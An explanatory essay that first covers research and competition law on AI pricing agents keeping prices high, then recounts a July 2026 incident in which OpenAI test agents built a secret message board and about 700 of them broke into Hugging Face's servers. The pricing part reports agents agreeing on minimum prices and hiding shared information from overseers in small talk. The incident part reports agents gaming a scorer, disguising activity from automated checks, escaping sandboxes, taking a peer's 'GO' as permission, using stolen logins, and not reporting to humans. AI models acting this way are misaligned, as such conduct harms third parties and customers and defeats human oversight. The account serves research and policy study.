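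OpenAI's o3 model rated each game out of ten for signs of illegal conduct. The share of games that scored seven or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These percentages are rough, because o3 was also one of the models tested and some of the messages it marked as collusion were between a buyer and a seller settling on a price, which is ordinary bargaining in many markets. The instructions also described each agent as "solely an execution algorithm" and assigned risk checks to another system, which may have made the agents less cautious. But the messages in which sellers agreed not to undercut one another are hard to read as anything other than collusion.

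### High prices without retaliation

Prices can also stay high when no seller threatens another. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* explains a result by Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and two colleagues about learning programs with "no swap regret". Over many rounds, such a program could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with another, for example by charging $35 every time it had charged $38. In 2024 Jason Hartline and two graduate students showed that prices are competitive when two such programs compete and reach equilibrium.

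Arunachaleswaran and Collina found that the most profitable way to play against such a program is to fix a probability for each price in advance, giving very high prices a high probability, and then draw a price at random every round. A seller that does this never reacts to its rival, so it cannot be making a threat.

An invented example shows why the learning program keeps its price high. Suppose a kettle costs each shop $20 and every customer buys from the cheaper shop. The unresponsive shop charges $40 on seven days in ten and between $25 and $38 on the other three. If the learning program charges $39, it makes the sale on seven days in ten and earns $19 each time, an average of $13.30 per customer. If it charges $24, it always makes the sale but earns only $4. It therefore learns to charge $39, and customers pay that price on most days.

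In this example, the unresponsive shop earns much less than its rival and might want to change its approach. Arunachaleswaran and his colleagues proved that, with suitable probabilities, both sellers earn nearly the same and neither would gain by switching programs. Many sets of probabilities also led to high prices, so the effect does not depend on choosing them precisely.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this collusion. Hartline thinks it isn't, because collusion requires at least two participants, and a seller must be able to avoid it by its own actions. He proposes allowing only pricing programs with no swap regret. He and his colleagues have devised a way to check for that property without seeing a program's code. Roth does not know what regulators should do. Banning the well-behaved program would make no sense, since prices fall when every seller uses it, and the other seller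 has only chosen a simple strategy that ignores its rival.

Bichler and colleagues found in experiments that two competing pricing programs kept prices high even though each learned only from its own profits and had no record of what the other charged. Both used UCB, a standard learning method that keeps a running average of the profit from each price and favours prices it has seldom tried. Prices stayed near the top of the allowed range, at 0.93 on a scale where 0 is cost and 1 is the maximum. Most of the other standard methods in the experiments ended near the competitive price.

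Given these results, an investigator cannot conclude that the programs are punishing price cuts just because prices are high, or that the market is competitive just because there is no sign of retaliation. Whether such high prices are illegal depends on what the law counts as an agreement.

### Slow learning, artificial markets and identical agents

Critics of the early experiments pointed out that Q-learning is far too slow for a real shop. At one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than 2,300 years at one price a day or about 19 months at one price a minute. The owner would lose money on random prices in the meantime. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but note that prices began to rise much earlier. The objection largely doesn't apply to language models, which are already trained when a shop starts using them.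 Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices within 300 periods, and prices in Keppo and colleagues' main experiment met the stability test after 195 periods on average.

A stronger objection is that the markets are artificial. Most of the experiments have two sellers and fixed costs and demand. Relaxing some of these simplifications made little difference. The Q-learning programs still reached an index of 0.70 when demand varied at random, and 0.71 when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's. Fish and colleagues also found high prices with random changes in demand and with products of unequal quality.

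The number of sellers matters more. When Keppo and colleagues ran the experiment with agents built on a DeepSeek model, prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers and 36% with three, but only 11% with four and 3% with five. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry about markets with few sellers than about a website where dozens of shops sell the same kettle.

Another objection is that the agents in most experiments are identical, while real sellers use different software and have different aims. To test this, Keppo and colleagues ran two-seller markets with the DeepSeek agents and repeated most of them with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. In the table, a "patient" agent is one instructed to give weight to future profits.

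| Two sellers | DeepSeek agents: price relative to competitive level | GPT-5-mini agents: price relative to competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient, with the same data | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one concerned only with immediate profit | +10% | +36% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| One larger model, one smaller model | +21% | Not tested |
| Both patient, both told to avoid collusion | Not tested | −29% |

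Differences in aims and data lowered prices with both DeepSeek and GPT-5-mini, as the theory predicts. A seller that cares only about today has no reason to fear retaliation, and a seller that cannot see its rival's prices cannot retaliate reliably. But with GPT-5-mini, prices still remained far above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues emphasise that collusion is fragile, which their DeepSeek results support better than their GPT-5-mini results.

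Using models of different sizes made almost no difference. The larger model tended to set a high price, and the smaller one learned to follow. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which studied markets that mixed different language models, similarly found that variety does not in itself reduce collusion. Some models tend to collude more than others, so replacing one seller's model could raise or lower prices. Keppo and colleagues found a larger effect when they paired a language-model agent with a Q-learning program, which is a very different kind of program. Prices never settled and ended only 2% to 8% above the competitive level.

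Real sellers may also be more alike than the objection assumes, because many could buy the same pricing service. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices even when they have many options. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently gave their branch of the code the same name.

A few words can move prices substantially, but high prices have appeared under several different wordings, including one meant to lower them. This makes it less likely that they are an accident of how researchers wrote the instructions. When Fish and colleagues told agents that profit received sooner is always preferable, the average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 without that instruction. Keppo and colleagues got a much larger effect with a stronger instruction, which told an agent to consider only immediate profit.

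In Keppo and colleagues' test, a direct instruction to avoid collusion reduced two patient agents' prices to just above cost. This was 29% below the competitive price, which in that market includes a profit margin. An owner worried about collusion therefore has a simple precaution, but it would mean giving up most of the profit, and regulators cannot easily check what instructions a company has given its agent. Because the agents are sensitive to wording, an owner can also raise prices by accident with a phrase that seems harmless.

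### Evidence from petrol stations

The main evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied how margins changed when stations adopted pricing software. According to Keppo and colleagues' summary, margins rose only when all the local competitors had adopted it.

Software can raise a station's profits without weakening competition, for example by predicting busy hours better than a manager does. That kind of gain should appear even if the station across the road still sets its prices by hand. The gain here appeared only when every local rival had the software, which suggests that the programs were affecting one another. Real customers also paid these prices, so the objection about artificial markets does not apply.

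However, the pattern does not show how the programs kept margins up. They may have learned to retaliate, or they may have reached high prices without any threat of retaliation, as in the work of Arunachaleswaran and his colleagues. Or the owners may have had an understanding with each other. Margins would look much the same in each case, and Calvano and colleagues note that companies rarely disclose how their pricing software works. Petrol is also an unusual product because it differs little between stations and drivers can often choose only among a few nearby.

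Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026), cited by Fish and colleagues, found that companies that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. This could reflect weaker competition, but a company can also raise its markup by charging each customer closer to the most that customer would pay.

Neither study shows what language-model agents do in real markets. Some companies, including Delta Air Lines and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu, have begun to use generative AI for pricing. But Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that such uses were too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

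## When are prices set by interacting agents illegal?

Suppose the two kettle shops both charge $40. If the owners agreed on that price, they have broken the law and could go to prison. If each owner chose it alone after looking at the other's page, they have usually done nothing illegal. Under competition law (antitrust law in the US), whether a price is legal depends mostly on how sellers arrived at it, and much less on how high it is.

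### Why the law looks for an agreement

In the US, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. It also prohibits "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without reaching an agreement. In a 2016 judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, the EU's Court of Justice said that a concerted practice involves coordination between companies, subsequent conduct on the market, and a causal link between the two.

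Neither rule stops a shop from watching its rival's public prices and responding to them. Ezrachi and Stucke (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion*, cite the US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* that parallel conduct is as consistent with companies making sensible decisions separately as it is with a conspiracy. If the wholesale price of kettles rises by $5, both shops will probably charge more without having agreed to anything. Even when prices stay high only because each shop expects the other to match a cut, each is acting rationally on its own, which is legal.

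Proving the agreement also proves most of the mental element. In criminal price-fixing cases, lower US courts have required prosecutors to prove only that an agreement existed and that the defendant knowingly joined it. They do not have to show that the defendant meant to harm customers or that prices rose. An owner who knowingly joins a price agreement is guilty even if the motive was to save a struggling high street. Without an agreement, an owner is not guilty of price-fixing, even if the high price is very profitable.

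Under American law, a price-fixing agreement is illegal *per se*, which means the court does not ask whether it did any harm. Courts judge many other arrangements, such as a contract to use software, under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. The Department of Justice can bring a section 1 case as a criminal prosecution or a civil suit. Its manual advises against prosecution when there is clear evidence that the people involved did not appreciate the consequences of their actions.

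In the US, an individual can face up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, or up to twice the gain or loss if that is more. The European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) warns businesses that individuals in the UK can also face criminal conviction.

### Four situations

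Ezrachi and Stucke sort cases involving pricing software into four categories, based on what people agreed to and what they intended. The table's kettle examples are new, and its last column combines Ezrachi and Stucke's assessment with later guidance.

| Situation | Kettle example | Evidence of agreement | Does present law reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenger | The owners agree on $40 and use software to hold the price there | Strong | Yes. In the US it is a crime |
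| Hub and spoke | Both shops send confidential sales data to one pricing service, which recommends $40 to each | Mixed | Yes, if the service exists to help its users collude. Otherwise it depends on what the shops knew and on the effects |
| Predictable agent | Each owner separately installs software that follows price rises and answers cuts, expecting the other to do the same | None | Usually not as an agreement. Perhaps as an unfair practice |
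| Self-learning machine | Each owner tells an agent to earn as much as it can, and the agents arrive at $40 | None | Probably not, if the agents only watch each other's prices |

Most of the agents in the pricing experiments belong in the last row. The best-known cases against companies belong in the first two.

### Posters, package holidays and rents

David Topkins was a director of a company that sold posters through Amazon Marketplace. According to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2015), he discussed prices with rival sellers in 2013, agreed with them to fix the prices of certain posters, and then agreed with them on pricing algorithms to coordinate the changes. The sales involved came to only $575,000, and prosecutors recommended the minimum fine of $20,000. Trod Ltd, a seller based in Birmingham, England, also admitted price-fixing, according to the Department of Justice's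 *Online Retailer Pleads Guilty for Fixing Prices of Wall Posters*. The crime was the sellers' agreement, which the software only carried out, and it would have been the same crime if they had changed every price by hand.

The *Eturas* case involved much less contact between the competitors. Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through an online booking system run by Eturas. On 27 August 2009, the system's administrator sent a message through its internal mail announcing that the system would cap discounts at 3% from 2 p.m. that day. Agencies could still give larger discounts by taking extra technical steps. None of them replied to the message. Lithuania's competition authority found that Eturas and 30 agencies had broken the law, though some of the agencies argued that they had never read the message.

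The EU court ruled that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined a concerted practice. The agency could rebut that presumption by publicly distancing itself, reporting the practice to the authorities or showing that it had consistently given discounts above the cap. A clear objection sent to the administrator could also be enough. But the court held that sending the message did not in itself prove that the agencies knew of it, because companies are entitled to the presumption of innocence. The cap in the software also did not prove that an agency unaware of the message had agreed to the cap. The Lithuanian court applied this guidance later in 2016, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017).

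Under *Eturas*, a company that knows what a shared system is doing therefore takes a risk by staying silent. A company that does not know has some protection, even if its prices have followed the cap throughout.

RealPage sells landlords software that recommends rents. The US government and several states sued the company in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that two of RealPage's products used competing landlords' confidential data, including new leases, renewals and expected occupancy, to recommend prices to all of them. The complaint alleged two agreements, one to share this information and one to use the software to align prices. It also alleged that landlords discussed pricing strategies at user meetings, and that built-in rules called "guardrails" tended to push rents up.

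The government did not have to argue that software had colluded, because landlords had signed contracts with a common provider and, according to the complaint, knew that the product was designed to align pricing. RealPage settled the civil case in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.

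A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). The litigation against landlords continued. One of them, LivCor, settled with nine states for $7 million in June, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). In July the Department of Justice proposed a settlement with another landlord, Willow Bridge, and explained it in its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026). A settlement is weaker authority than a judgment because the court does not decide whether the conduct was illegal.

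Sharing a pricing service is not always enough for liability in the US. A hub-and-spoke case traditionally also needs a "rim", an agreement among the competitors, as Suarez, Berger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Agentic AI*. The competitors do not have to meet to form one. In a 1939 Supreme Court case that Ezrachi and Stucke cite, a cinema owner approached eight film distributors separately and told each that the others were receiving the same invitation. The distributors joined a conspiracy by going along with the plan. But a rim is hard to find if each competitor buys the same software without knowing or caring who else uses it. In October 2024 a federal court in New Jersey dismissed a price-fixing claim against a hospitality company for lack of evidence of a hub-and-spoke arrangement, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

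The source of the data also matters. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the European Commission's 2023 guidelines allow companies to feed public data into pricing software, but warn that pooling sensitive data in a tool that competitors share could amount to collusion. Two kettle agents that only read public price pages are using data lawfully under these guidelines.

### When nobody agreed

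If each owner separately installs predictable software, there is no agreement to prosecute. Ezrachi and Stucke suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could try section 5 of its founding statute, which prohibits unfair practices and does not require an agreement. The FTC has lost cases of this kind. In *Ethyl* (1984), an appeals court required evidence that the companies had either agreed on a practice that made it easier to avoid competing or acted oppressively. Anticompetitive intent or the lack of a legitimate business reason could show that they had acted oppressively. Ezrachi and Stucke conclude that owners might be liable if they wanted high prices or knew that these were the natural and probable result.

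Ezrachi and Stucke call liability unclear when the machine is self-learning, because its owner has no such intention and cannot predict whether prices will rise. Harrington (2018) takes a firmer view in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, arguing that programs do not violate section 1 if they collude by choosing their own pricing rules without human intervention.

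The difference between a predictable agent and a self-learning machine therefore depends largely on what the owner knows, which can change while the software stays the same. An owner who gives an agent a profit target and thinks no more about it has a self-learning machine. If the owner then reads in the agent's plans that it is keeping prices up to avoid a price war, and leaves it running because the profits are good, the owner looks much more like someone who chose a predictable agent. But this awareness would only help the FTC argue unfairness, and would not create an agreement under section 1.

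In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority can also open a market investigation, and may be able to remedy coordination without establishing whether the companies reached any understanding. This suits self-learning agents better than a prosecution does, because the regulator can try to change how the market works without finding anyone at fault.

### New rules and official warnings

California's AB 325, which was signed on October 6, 2025, and took effect in 2026, covers pricing algorithms in all industries. Its main provision makes it unlawful to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade (Counsel Stack, *California § 16729*, 2025). The law also prohibits coercing someone into adopting a price that such an algorithm recommends. As the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke explains, the definition covers any method that two or more persons use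 and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or other commercial term.

The definition is broad and does not require the data to be confidential. If both kettle shops bought the same pricing agent and it read their public pages, it might well count as a common pricing algorithm. But the shops would break the law only if there were also a conspiracy or coercion. For this reason, an analysis on Mondaq suggests that AB 325 may add little to what California's existing antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, already prohibited.

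The larger change in AB 325 is that a plaintiff can begin a lawsuit by alleging only facts that make a conspiracy plausible. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, a plaintiff bringing a federal claim under section 1 must also allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. That is very hard when the public can see only that two agents charge the same price. Plaintiffs in California may therefore get further, and perhaps obtain the agents' instructions and messages, but they must still prove the conspiracy. Violations of the Cartwright Act can be crimes, and a companion law, SB 763, raised the criminal and civil penalties, as the law firm Pillsbury notes.

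New York's law, A1417B, is narrower and would not apply to kettles. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, gives it as an example of how other states and cities have dealt only with algorithmic pricing recommendations for homes.

Competition authorities have mostly responded to AI agents by issuing warnings and applying existing law. In March 2026 the CMA acknowledged that agents could in theory learn to coordinate without human instruction, but noted that businesses' current use of them "may be modest". It advised companies that use language models for pricing to test different wordings of their prompts and to consider adding explicit instructions against collusion. TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law* reports that two days before publishing this advice, the CMA had announced an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared sensitive information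 through a pricing tool run by the data company CoStar. The investigation concerns a suspected hub-and-spoke arrangement, which does not depend on any agent having learned to collude.

The US Department of Justice warned in March 2026 that using algorithms and AI to collude is a "red flag", according to Baker McKenzie. In May 2026, Mexico's competition authority was considering going further, with a negligence-based approach that could make software providers liable for failing to prevent collusion, even without proof that they intended it.

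### Can two agents make an agreement for their owners?

In Anthropic's pricing game, agents with a private channel explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Suppose that, in real trade, one of the kettle agents wrote "let us both stay at $40" and the other accepted. Neither owner told the agents to do this, and neither read the messages. It is unsettled whether the two shops have made an agreement.

One argument for holding companies liable when their agents agree on prices is that companies always act through others. A shop cannot escape liability because its sales manager, rather than its owner, made the deal with a rival. The European Commission's guidelines apply similar reasoning to software. A passage quoted in *Agentic AI*, by Prompers, Ford and colleagues, compares an algorithm to an employee or consultant working under a company's "direction or control", and holds the company liable for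 prices the algorithm determined. Suarez and colleagues add that agents can already make deals. At a technology event, one agent phoned a hotel to book a room and the hotel's own agent took the booking. A shop that accepts the purchases its agent negotiates would have some difficulty disowning the agent's promise about prices.

The message can also be a price listing. In the early 1990s, the US government alleged that airlines had negotiated fares through a shared computer system for publishing them. According to the government, an airline would propose an increase by listing a higher fare that would go on sale at a future date, and the others would signal agreement by listing the same fare and date. The airlines settled the case, and the settlements largely stopped them from posting such dates. Agents that can communicate only through a public listings board could develop a similar code,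 although the alleged airline negotiations were between people.

American and European law both look for a meeting of minds between companies, and it is doubtful that two programs can supply one. Ezrachi and Stucke write that computers which settle on high prices have not agreed in the conventional sense. But they were writing about programs that watch prices, and their point is less convincing for agents that exchange an offer and an acceptance in plain English. The Commission's guidelines make a company responsible for its algorithm if a practice would be illegal offline, but they leave open whether an exchange between two agents is the same practice as an agreement between two people.

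Liability is also harder to determine when it depends on what a company knew. In *Eturas*, an agency's liability depended on whether it was aware of the message, and the judgment does not address whether an AI agent's reading of a message counts as its owner's. The same problem arises in UK cases on information passed through an intermediary. Suarez and colleagues explain that a company that gave information to an intermediary has a defence if it did not know the intermediary would pass it to a competitor.

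The case for liability is therefore stronger against companies than against individuals. A regulator seeking a fine could point to the messages and argue that the company chose the agent, set its goal and gave it a channel to a competitor. According to Prompers and colleagues, enforcers will probably ask whether the company could have predicted or prevented the collusion. A US prosecutor would have to prove that a particular person knowingly joined a conspiracy, which seems impossible if nobody had read the messages. But under the reasoning in *Eturas*, an owner who learns of the exchange and says nothing may be presumed to have accepted it.

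Agents may also hide the information they exchange. The CMA cites experiments in which agents that were told not to share sensitive information learned to conceal it in a message about the weather. An owner or investigator who checked the log would see only small talk.

### Regulating the algorithm instead

Since an agreement between agents is hard to find or even define, some people want rules that don't require one. An early draft of AB 325, available on LegiPlex (2025), would have banned any pricing algorithm that used nonpublic competitor data or was trained on it, and a prosecutor would not have needed to prove a conspiracy. Lawmakers dropped the ban. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) takes this as a sign that they were wary of a broad law that might discourage innovation. The ban would have covered software like RealPage's but not agents that reach high prices by reading public pages,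 as most of those in the experiments did.

Other proposals would cover those agents too. Harrington outlines a way to make collusion by autonomous programs unlawful, and Hartline would allow only pricing programs with the "no swap regret" property. A legislature could also prohibit software that punishes rivals for cutting their prices.

The main objection to a ban on punishment is that it would penalise ordinary reactions to rivals. When one kettle shop cuts its price to $35 and the other matches it, the match works as a punishment because it makes the cut less profitable. But it also benefits customers, who can now buy a kettle for $35 at either shop. A ban on following price increases would catch shops that were both passing on a higher wholesale cost. An order to stop taking rivals into account would also be hard to obey, because a shop that ignores its competitors' prices will either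 lose its customers or charge less than it needs to.

Regulators can test software in ways that they cannot test a human manager. They could copy an agent, place it in a simulated market and force its rival to cut prices, as Calvano and colleagues did. But it would be hard to draw the line between lawful and unlawful pricing, because the programs in that experiment retaliated only briefly, much like a shop that matches a rival's weekend sale and then puts its price back up. The test would also miss a seller that keeps prices high by choosing them at random and never reacting to anyone. Since a few words in the instructions can change how language-model agents set prices, regulators would have to test each agent with its owner's actual instructions and data.

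The objection is therefore strong against any rule that makes an owner a criminal because of how an agent responds to public prices. It is much weaker against a ban on feeding competitors' confidential data into pricing software, since a shop can react to its rivals without seeing their private records. It is also weaker against measures that change the market without punishing anyone. Competition authorities already block some mergers because the merged companies would make tacit collusion more likely, even though that collusion would be legal.

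## How did about 700 AI agents come to attack Hugging Face?

The pricing agents in most experiments could affect one another only through a market. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI found a way to write to one another, and about 700 of them joined in breaking into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had not asked them to attack another company and had meant to keep them apart.

The most detailed account of the agents' behavior comes from Wijk and colleagues. Two of them work at METR and one at Redwood Research, both organisations that study risks from AI. They spent six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report on 26 August, the same day their findings appeared.

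### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. Each task names a flaw in a piece of software, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The instructions ruled out any other route. OpenAI switched off some of its safeguards for the test to measure the most its models could do. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Each was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access.

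Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw is real but gives no way to reach the flag. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI's technical report states that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

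An agent given an impossible task could only fail or look for another way to pass, and these agents rarely gave up. About 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

Training may also have taught the internal model some of its bad behavior. OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and that some had earned rewards by doing so. In rare cases, agents had also left one another messages when they had no permitted way to communicate. OpenAI thinks this came from training in which agents were allowed to work together. The increase in probing is consistent with training having taught the behavior, but it does not rule out other explanations.

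### The message board that OpenAI wiped

Agents had built a message board once before. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that was missing a file left a note in an internal store of software packages, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Many agents installed software from this store, so others found the note and began leaving their own. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages through the store. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

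On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator access to it. The company rebuilt the store, which wiped the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand why the messages between agents mattered. Staff fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed with the same impossible tasks and the same persistent model.

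### How the agents found one another

Late on 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed signs of other agents in the rebuilt store, so it left a request for help there. It did not know that a few agents had started exchanging messages in another part of the store about five hours earlier.

Other agents came across the request while searching the store for something useful. One wrote in its reasoning trace, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The messages were strings of abbreviations that people would struggle to follow, but new agents often understood them immediately. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000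 messages and files.

At first, agents mostly asked for help with their own tasks. That changed when they found a way to work out the correct flag for any task, which took them less than four hours, according to a summary by Wijk and colleagues. The agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, which OpenAI's version of the test did not do.

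The mistake gave agents with different tasks a common interest. A way to fool the scorer would help every agent with an impossible task, whereas a hint about one program helps only the agents working on it. Before the attack, most of the activity on the board went into joint projects to find a way to fool the scorer. Agents also tried to disguise what they were doing, mainly from automated checks.

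### A coordinator and some rules

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes, and the successor began organising the work. While it was active, about a tenth of all assignments on the board came from it. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

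No person had given the successor any authority. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated a peer's assignment much like an instruction from a user. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this. Other agents gave out around nine in ten assignments, and the successor did not lead the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents also developed rules for sharing work. A file or project could have an "owner", and an agent could post "HOLD" or "VETO" to stop others from interfering. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate looked up what the team had done in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate.

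The rules often failed. One agent invited vetoes on a risky step, waited about 40 seconds, and went ahead. Another complained that a group of agents was blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause. The board was therefore much less orderly than a company with managers, but it could still direct hundreds of agents towards the same goal.

### Risks taken for the group

Some of the joint projects depended on agents that were willing to fail their own tasks. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees how the scorer treats it. With a shared board, one agent could submit and the others could study what happened. On 11 July, one volunteer submitted after about half a dozen agents had helped it prepare, and its submission revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

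The successor appointed recruiters to find agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to take part in such experiments. One agent promised to volunteer and then tried to delay. It had written, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." A recruiter pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and could save hundreds of others. The agent's reasoning trace indicates that it gave in, but Wijk and colleagues are not certain that it went through with the experiment.

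Many agents believed they had little to lose by sacrificing their runs, because they had already seen the flag for their task and thought the scorer would disqualify them for it. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run for the group, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed these experiments had prepared one of its own, but cancelled it minutes before submitting because the experiment might have spoiled its score.

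The evidence that the group achieved more than a lone agent could have is strongest for the experiments on the scorer, because an agent that has stopped running cannot use what it learns. For other achievements, such as building solvable versions of many impossible target programs, the claim rests on an untested judgment by Wijk and colleagues. The agents never used those programs, and by 13 July they had not found a general way past the scorer they imagined. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction.

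### The attack

The attack on Hugging Face started as a minor part of the cheating effort. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed that Hugging Face hosted records from a similar test, but that the owner had to approve each request to see them. It asked on the board whether anyone had a Hugging Face login. The next day, an agent named 38148c found working logins that users had left exposed online, and posted them.

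Early on 11 July, the same agent found a weakness that let it read files on a Hugging Face server. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it for the others. Hundreds of agents then abandoned other projects to join in. That afternoon, an agent named JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems and became one of several coordinators that divided the work into "lanes".

About 700 agents joined the attack. They included over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before it began, though some of these may have taken part only briefly. The attack peaked on the afternoon of 11 July, when about 60% of the messages and files on the board were about it.

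According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the agents and said that most of them did not work. But any agent could build on a success that another had posted. OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours the agents went from running commands in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

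At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including JAN183411, stopped running at the same time. All eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the main coordinators had stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they do not know which. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### How the companies found out

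Hugging Face detected the intrusion with monitoring software that uses AI to sort security alerts. Its staff then tried to analyse the attacker's actions with commercial AI models, but these blocked the requests because the records were full of attack commands. The staff instead used a freely available model on their own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know who was behind it.

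OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's own systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins because of the break-in, which connected the two investigations.

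OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, responded that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had software that monitored reasoning traces for misbehavior, but it had not been running it on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly with one another. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring after the incident, when it already knew what to look for.

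### What the agents wrote about right and wrong

Many agents recognised that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, but then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task.

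Agents also accepted permission from peers that had no right to give it. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system because its task did not cover this. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and continued.

The same process sometimes restrained them. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea. Yet both were using systems the agents had broken into, and Wijk and colleagues think the agent that vetoed the email probably took part in the attack. A different agent decided it would be wrong to restart or delete Hugging Face's servers, but kept using stolen logins.

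Some agents refused to take part. One saw what was happening on the board and wrote that it was "clearly unethical. We won't." Fewer than 10% of the agents that had spent hours on the board stayed out of the attack, and some of those may have had other reasons. But agents that disapproved of the cheating may have left the board earlier, so this figure does not show how a typical agent would respond. The transcripts also cannot show whether the agents that joined would have refused if they had been alone. Controlled experiments would be needed to test that.

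No agent is known to have told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered it. One thought that reporting exposed logins was not its task, and another noted that there was no user to notify. Some raised concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. No human was taking part in these conversations, so the lack of an obvious person to contact was a real obstacle. But the agents, which spent days looking for ways to cheat, did not look for a way to report the attack.

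### What the agents wanted

According to OpenAI, a primary driver was that agents wanted to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, think that most wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had AI software read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason each agent gave.

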